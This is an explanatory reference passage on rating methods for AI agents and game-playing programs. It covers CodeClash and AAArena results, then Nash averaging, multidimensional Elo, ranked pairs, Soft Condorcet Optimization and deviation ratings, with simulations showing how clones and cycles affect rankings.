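The live system was overconfident in the two team games because it counted each episode as four results. In simulations of Word Association with this error, 1.7% of the pairs ordered with at least 95% confidence were in the wrong order, compared with 0.3% without it.

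A more basic limitation is that the scheduler assumes one strength per model in each game. It can therefore rank two models with confidence based almost entirely on their games against other models. Suppose X has won 75% of 400 games against ten equally strong opponents, and Y has won 40% of 400 games against the same ten. X's rating is about 260 points higher, nearly ten standard errors, so the scheduler treats the order as settled, even though Y might have a trick that beats X in 80% of their games.

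A new pair starts with its full target, so X and Y would play at least a few games before the scheduler stopped them. Even if they went on to play 40 games and Y won 32, the fit would still put X about 175 points ahead with almost complete confidence. The ranking would reflect X's better overall record rather than their head-to-head results.

The scheduler would therefore schedule too few games within cycles that include models with very different overall records. KataGo and its trained attacker are an extreme case, since the attacker loses to almost every other opponent. A cycle among equals, as in rock-paper-scissors, would be less affected because the three ratings would be nearly the same and every pair would play its full number of games.

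The published tests do not show how often this happens. The team simulated results by assigning each model a single strength, so the simulations could not contain real cycles. The chess replay used real games, but the team compared its fitted ranking with another fitted ranking, so a lower-rated model that regularly beat a higher-rated one would not have counted as an error.

In the live system, pairs of models rated at least 400 points apart in a game played an average of seven episodes. That is enough to notice a lower-rated model that beats a higher-rated one nearly every time, but not one that wins 60% of the time. Playing a random sample of settled pairs to the full target number of episodes would show whether such upsets are common. Rating methods designed to handle cycles would also need those extra results.

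The uneven schedule also affects the ratings. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each of the top three models and adding it back. Each model's overall rating ended 61 to 71 points lower. The simulated scheduler had mostly given the returning model opponents with similar ratings, and one overall rating cannot accurately represent a model whose strength varies from game to game.

### Familiar games and unfamiliar rules

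Game Arena announces its games in advance, and models' training data probably includes a lot about chess and poker. All the models in the ten-model chess event favoured the Sicilian Defence opening, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added a version that starts from 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed similar, which shows that it did not depend on one memorised opening, but the new version still tested ordinary chess.

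General game playing contests, which AAAI began hosting in 2005, remove most of this advantage. A program receives the rules in a formal language at the start of the match, has a short time to prepare, and then plays without human help. This format rewards methods that work across many games, though only games the formal language can describe. A similar contest for language models would need newly invented games, because a model may recognise a known game from its rules.

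### CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had language models write programs to compete in six games, including poker, a snake game and Core War, in which programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. A tournament between two models has 15 rounds. In each round, each model edits its code in up to 30 steps, and then the two programs play each other. The models receive the logs but cannot see the other side's code. Only what they have written in their own files carries over from earlier rounds.

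Eight models played 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating (1389), followed by GPT-5 (1360) and o3 (1343). Each of the three led in at least one game, but Sonnet 4.5 came fourth in poker.

Models seldom recovered after falling behind. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. But the models' working habits suggest they also adapted badly. For six of the eight, neither the logs nor any test results justified the edits in more than 65% of rounds. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tested their changes in only about one round in five.

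Sonnet 4.5 did not win a single round against a program by a human expert. That result comes from one very strong opponent, so Yang and colleagues later added a broader test. They collected 58 human programs for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and ranked them from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the weakest program's code and plays seven rounds against each human program in turn. To move up, it has to win the last round and enough of the others, and its run ends when it first fails. The table compares each model's best of five runs with its rating against other models.

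| Model | RobotRumble rating | Human programs passed, of 58 | Core War rating | Human programs passed, of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

GPT-5 mini got past every human program except the best one in RobotRumble and all but four in Core War, a much better result than losing every round suggests. Yang and colleagues describe the two sets of rankings as broadly consistent, but for these four models they are nearly opposite, with five of the six pairs of models changing order in each game.

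The difference in format may explain much of this. On the human ladder, opponents never change their code, and a model needs to beat only the current one. One opponent that the model struggles against can end its run, even if it could have beaten everyone higher up. A good result shows that a model can keep writing programs that beat the next fixed opponent, but its final program might lose to opponents it passed earlier.

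Giving models access to their opponents' code had mixed effects. In a Core War test with three models, GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points, while the other two did slightly worse. GPT-5 looked at its opponent's code in only 13% of rounds, compared with 99% for Sonnet 4.5. The normal rules of CATArena, another contest between AI-written programs, give agents the other entrants' code and the tournament logs between rounds. This lets agents learn from the best entry, but it could also fill the field with near-copies of it.

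### AAArena

AAArena uses 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, along with 1,920 programs that human contestants had written for them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested seven AI agents on it. (This is Kaisen Yang; CodeClash's first author is John Yang.) For each game, an agent gets the rules and the code of one human program, which ranks 40th. It then has two kinds of feedback:

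- 128 practice tests against opponents of its choice, with detailed replays.
- 16 evaluations against the whole pool of human programs for that game, which report its rating, its rank and its result against each opponent.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place on the human ladders in six of the 12 games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each did so in four, and no agent did so in the other six. Opus 5.5 worked in Anthropic's Claude Code and the others in OpenAI's Codex, so the comparison covers the software as well as the models.

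The agents did better in games with shorter rules. They topped five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the other six. Yang and colleagues link this to the difficulty of turning complex rules into a good strategy. But the games with longer rules also had more human programs to beat, an average of 222 compared with 98, so the rules may not fully explain the difference.

An agent can finish first without beating the human leader. Its rating is set so that its expected total score against the pool equals its actual total, which in effect ranks agents by total score.

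AAArena has no held-out pool, so it uses the same frozen programs to give feedback and to determine the final score, which is the highest rating from any full evaluation. This is like awarding Kaggle prizes based on the public leaderboard. The AAArena team acknowledges that the scores do not measure how well a program would do against new opponents.

Taking the best of 16 scores rewards luck, as publishing the best of several variants did on Chatbot Arena. If a program plays 200 matches and chance affects each independently, its rating has a standard error of at least 25 points. The highest-scoring of 16 equally good versions would then be rated about 43 points too high on average. Agents can also use the reports to tune their programs to the pool.

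Luck cannot explain all the first places. In Pacman, a maze game, Opus 5.5's rating of 2704 was at least 467 points above the best human program's. In MoneCraft, a mining game, its lead was between 28 and 99 points, so choosing the best score could have mattered more. Holding back some of the human programs until the end would be a simple way to measure both luck and tuning to the pool.

In the strategy game Dorado, GLM-5.3 rose from 41st to second place, mainly by spreading its miners over different mines and concentrating upgrades on two heroes. Both changes sound useful against many opponents, which gives some reason to expect broader skill. Other revisions dropped it to 43rd and 46th, and it returned to its best version before trying again.

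More practice helped GLM-5.3 only a little. Yang and colleagues tripled its practice allowance in four games where it had fallen short. Its best rating rose in two games and stayed the same in the other two, and it still did not reach first place in any of them.

The choice of practice opponents seemed to matter more. The team compared four ways of choosing them in three games: letting GLM-5.3 choose, starting at rank 30 and moving up, picking at random, and using only the top four human programs. Practising only against the top four gave the lowest rating in all three games. One likely reason is that an agent learns little from losing every match, a problem that also arose in training KataGo's attacker.

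The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. If all four methods were equally good, there would be a one-in-16 chance that the same method came last in all three games. Results also varied between runs. GLM-5.3 scored 2097 in one Pacman experiment and 2704 in another, with what appear to be identical settings. That 607-point gap is far bigger than the 31-point difference between the method where it chose its own opponents and the one where it moved up from rank 30.

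## Rating methods built to resist duplicates and cycles

Game Arena gives ten games equal weight, and AAArena in effect ranks programs by total score, so both rankings depend on which games or opponents the organisers included. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this dependence by changing how rankings are calculated from existing match results.

### Nash averaging

A second scissors player in a rock-paper-scissors contest puts rock ahead of paper under plain averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. It works out how much each opponent should count:

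1. Convert each win rate into log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. An even match gives 0, and a 99% win rate gives 4.6.
2. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly pick an entrant. A player's payoff is the log-odds that its pick beats the other player's.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a mix of picks that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, use the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread.
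4. Rate each entrant by its average log-odds against this mix.

Suppose that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 99% of the time. With three players, the mix gives each a weight of 1/3. With a second scissors player, the weights are 1/3 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 1/6 for each scissors. Rock's rating is then

(1/3 × −4.6) + (1/6 × 4.6) + (1/6 × 4.6) = 0

and the other three players also get 0. A plain average of log-odds over the four players would give rock 1.15 and paper −1.15.

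If one entrant beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the mix consists of that entrant alone, so Nash averaging always ranks it first. When applied to average winnings in the 2008 no-limit poker contest, the method gives the same order as the run-off did, and extra copies of the weakest program would not change that order.

The drawback is that most of the results no longer affect the ratings. In the payoff table of four invented programs at the start of this reference, A beats everyone, so the ratings of the others depend only on their games against A. B and C each win 45% of those games and tie for second place, even though B beats C 60% of the time and does much better than C against D.

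### How a near-tie can move a third entrant

Small errors in the payoff table can also change the ratings greatly. In an example adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B in 82% of games, and B beats C in 82%. If C wins 501 of 1,000 games against A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If A wins 501 instead, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight, and B's rating falls by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points.

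Chance typically shifts the result of a 1,000-game match between equals by about 16 games, so luck could easily decide which of these happens. B's results are the same in both cases, which would make the drop hard to explain to B's developer. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the jump. Their method guarantees only that a mix unbeatable in a slightly inaccurate table is nearly unbeatable in the true one.

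### Agents against tasks

Nash averaging also works when agents attempt tasks instead of playing each other. In the imagined game, one player picks an agent and tries to get a high score, while the other picks a task and tries to keep the score low. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents whose order reverses when someone adds a slightly altered copy of task 3. The last column gives their Nash averages, which are the same with or without the copy.

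| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86.0 | 83.8 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

The equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3, and none on task 2, so A's excellent score on task 2 adds nothing to its rating.

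Nash averaging recognises duplicates only by their results. If each current agent scores the same on two tasks, it treats the tasks as one, even if they test different abilities. This can greatly favour a narrow system. For example, a general system might score 80 on each of 17 tasks and 30 on an eighteenth, while a specialist scores 0 on the 17 and 100 on the last. Their plain averages are 77 and 6, but both have a Nash average of 53. The plain average is the better guide for someone looking for broad competence.

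Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included learning programs, a human player and a program that did nothing. The human tied for first with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that AI had not yet surpassed people at Atari. They thought the collection had too many games that suited the programs.

The tie arises partly because the method gives the same top rating to every agent with weight in the equilibrium. Still, it shows that the programs had not yet caught up with people on every game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the human benchmark on all 57 games in the full collection, so the 2018 result is now of historical interest.

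### Multidimensional Elo

The same paper introduced multidimensional Elo, which aims to predict results within cycles. In its simplest form, each entrant has a strength r and two further numbers, u and v. The log-odds that A beats B are

r_A − r_B + (u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B)

If u and v are the coordinates of a point, the part in brackets can describe a cycle. For example, rock, scissors and paper sit at equal distances around a circle, and each beats the next.

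On the results of eight Go programs, multidimensional Elo picked the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle that ordinary Elo had mostly got wrong. It predicted that AlphaGo's position-judging version would beat the move-proposing one 72% of the time, and the true figure was 70%. But a formula with three numbers per entrant will fit known results better than one with a single number, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not report predictions for games left out of the fit. Multidimensional Elo also does not solve the clone problem, because r is still an average over the whole pool.

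### Three football teams in a cycle

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used Nash averaging to choose test opponents for simulated two-a-side football. They had ten teams, trained with different methods, play a million matches. The Nash equilibrium gave all its weight to three teams, A, B and C. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

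Elo ranked B first, C second and A fifth. By the Elo formula, B should have scored about 60% against A, but it won only 40.3% of their matches. An organiser who kept the top three teams by Elo would have dropped A, even though B struggled against it.

Liu and colleagues then scored newly trained teams by their goal difference against these three, weighted as in the equilibrium. The new team with the highest Elo rating in a tournament among the new teams did not score best. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the new teams were less varied than the three test opponents. Choosing a small, varied set of opponents seems a good use of Nash averaging, because it does not require trusting the exact ratings.

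### Tasks as voters

Voting methods treat each task as a voter and use only its ranking of the agents, so a task that awards 10,000 points counts no more than one that awards 10. But rankings leave out the size of the differences between agents, so an agent that wins a task narrowly gets as much credit as one that wins it easily.

A voting rule called ranked pairs handles cycles by ignoring the weakest evidence. Suppose that nine tasks produce these majorities:

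| Pair | Majority |
|---|---|
| A over B | 7 to 2 |
| B over C | 6 to 3 |
| C over A | 5 to 4 |

The rule accepts results from largest margin to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by the smallest margin, the rule accepts the first two results and skips the third, so the final order is A, B, C. A Condorcet winner always comes first, because no accepted result can place anyone above it.

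Ranked pairs also guarantees that adding clones of an agent does not change which agent wins, except that one clone may replace another as the winner. The guarantee does not cover duplicate tasks, because each copy adds a vote. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example, tasks 1 and 2 favour A over C and task 3 favours C, so A wins by two votes to one. Adding one copy of task 3 produces a tie, and adding a second makes C the winner.

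### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Another voting rule, called Kemeny–Young, picks the order that disagrees with the votes as little as possible, counting one disagreement each time a vote ranks a pair the other way round. With three agents there are only six orders to check, but with 16 there are about 21 trillion. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate the best order by giving each agent a rating between 0 and 100. Whenever a task ranks A above B, the method adds a penalty of

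1 / (1 + e^((b − a)/τ × −1))

where a and b are their ratings and τ is a constant. The penalty is close to 0 if A's rating is much higher, 0.5 if the ratings are equal, and close to 1 if B's is much higher. The computer adjusts the ratings in small steps to reduce the total penalty, then sorts the agents by rating.

Soft Condorcet Optimization can rank agents differently from Elo. In one of Lanctot and colleagues' examples, three agents finish in the order A, B, C on two tasks and C, A, B on three. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others on three of the five tasks. But A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C wins only six, so Elo puts A first, while Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first.

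Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest possible total penalty always give a Condorcet winner the maximum rating. More tasks rank the winner above any given rival than below it, so raising its rating always reduces the total. But the computer may not find the lowest total. On thousands of real sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources, the method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time with more.

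The method works well when most pairs of agents have never met. In simulations of four-player contests among 20 agents, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Elo did about as well when the contests were random, but worse when agents faced others of similar skill, as on a ladder.

The advantage was smaller on real games. Lanctot and colleagues ranked 52,958 players of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, and used the ranking to predict the finishing order in 3,000 games they had set aside. The method put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. This may slightly overstate the method's lead, because 8.10 was its lowest error during fitting, and the error rose again afterward.

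*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) later used the method to combine results across games, treating each game as a voter. It did this for one set of 19 held-out games and another of 360 computer-generated games.

### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging requires a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Other games can have several Nash equilibria that lead to different ratings, and adding a clone might change which one the calculation picks. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extended equilibrium-based ratings to games with any number of players, but did not preserve the resistance to clones. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that preserves it.

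Their method uses a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who picks a combination of choices at random, one for each player. Before the draw, each player can agree to follow the coordinator or commit to a fixed choice. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can do better on average by committing to a fixed choice. The deviation rating of a choice is

average payoff from always making that choice − average payoff from following the coordinator

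which is never above zero in an equilibrium. Many arrangements are possible, so the method selects the ratings as follows:

1. Find the arrangement that makes the highest rating as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices that reach this maximum.
3. Do the same for the remaining choices, without changing the fixed ratings, until every choice has one.

A clone has the same payoffs as the original, so it gets the same rating and adds no new constraint. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and do not change when someone adds clones. If one choice is at least as good as another in every situation, its rating is at least as high. In the games that Nash averaging can handle, these ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

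They tried the method on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they make the same throw and some wins are worth more than others. By changing how often different kinds of player appeared in the pool, they could make rock, paper or scissors come first under a plain average, but the deviation ratings of the three stayed equal.

### A four-way tie among language models

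Resistance to duplicates could matter on leaderboards where anyone can supply the questions, because a developer could submit many similar questions that suit its own model. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) found that Elo-based ratings can reflect and even reinforce such biases in the data.

Chatbot Arena compares only two models on each question, so Marris and colleagues instead used LiveBench, which had scores for every model on 18 tasks. They did not apply Nash averaging to models and tasks because it concentrates on the hardest tasks. If one task is broken and every model scores zero on it, the side that picks tasks will always pick that one, and all the models will tie.

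They therefore set up a three-player game in which two players each pick a model and the third picks a task. The first player's payoff is its model's score on the task minus the other model's, and the second player's payoff is the reverse. The third player's payoff is the size of the difference, so it gains nothing from a task that all models fail.

On data from August 2024, four models tied for first: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had a different strength. For example, Claude did well at writing code, Gemini at summarising and GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle. Elo gave almost the same ratings as plain averaging, and neither produced this tie.

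The tie is a reasonable answer if nobody knows which of these abilities a user needs. It is less helpful to someone who wants one model for many kinds of work, since a few tasks that separate a model from its rivals can be enough to give it a share of first place. A deviation rating is also harder to interpret than an Elo rating, because the difference between two models' ratings does not convert to a win probability.

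Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help improve a group of players. They started with eight random strategies for each player in two small games, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random strategies. In the game where one side's gain was the other's loss, plain averages and deviation ratings both brought the group closer to equilibrium. In the other game, only deviation ratings did. This is encouraging, but results from two small games are weak evidence of how the method would affect the development of language models.

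### Testing the methods with clones

The proofs for these methods mostly assume that the organiser already has accurate results. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly different methods learn to rank agents correctly when results are noisy and arrive one at a time. In each round of active evaluation, the method chooses a task and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its ranking.

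In the main simulation, Lanctot and colleagues chose a true order for eight agents, then generated a somewhat different order for each of 50 tasks. In a second version, they added eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents but judged only the order of the original eight. They also simulated scores from published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the percentage of agent pairs in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

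| Method | Simulation | With eight clones | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2% | 0.3% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Nash averaging, recalculated from all results | 8.8% | 11.6% | – |
| Nash averaging, updated after each result | – | 1.0% | 10.6% |

Elo did better in the clone test than both ranked pairs and the recalculated form of Nash averaging, even though it has no protection against clones. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Nash averaging did badly because it gives more weight to tasks with low scores, where the order of the agents can be far from the true one. But the two forms of Nash averaging had very different results in the test, so some of the error comes from how the calculation uses early, noisy data.

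The experiment does not show that resistance to clones is useless. The clones were copies of agents chosen at random, so they did not consistently favour anyone. A developer who entered eight copies of one carefully chosen program could do more damage. The clones also left less data about the original agents. With 16 agents instead of eight, only 23% of random pairings are between two originals, so even a method immune to clones would take longer to rank them.

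The Atari results have a different bias, which favors Soft Condorcet Optimization. Nobody knows the true order of those agents, so Lanctot and colleagues judged each method against the order that disagrees least with the individual games, which is the order Soft Condorcet Optimization looks for. The plain average's result is still a useful warning, because that method did best in the simulation but worst on Atari, with a 26% error, even after the team rescaled the scores for each game.

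In a simulation with more varied tasks, a method that looks for a representative subset of tasks had the lowest error in identifying and ordering the top three agents, 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.050 for Elo. Its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so the improvement may have come from how it combined the scores rather than from choosing tasks more carefully.

### Opponents and tasks that nobody included

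These methods can only reweight existing results. Before researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, KataGo's record contained no games against anyone who used the ring attack deliberately, so no formula applied to that record could have revealed the weakness. Likewise, no reweighting of Atari scores can show whether an agent can hold a conversation.

Once the attacker is in the pool, the choice of rating method matters again. In a large field, adding the attacker would barely change KataGo's average, but it would change KataGo's rating under Nash averaging much more. KataGo, the attacker and a human amateur form a cycle, so Nash averaging would give all three the same rating in a contest among them. This would alert a reader to KataGo's weakness, but it would also put the strongest Go program of its time level with an amateur.
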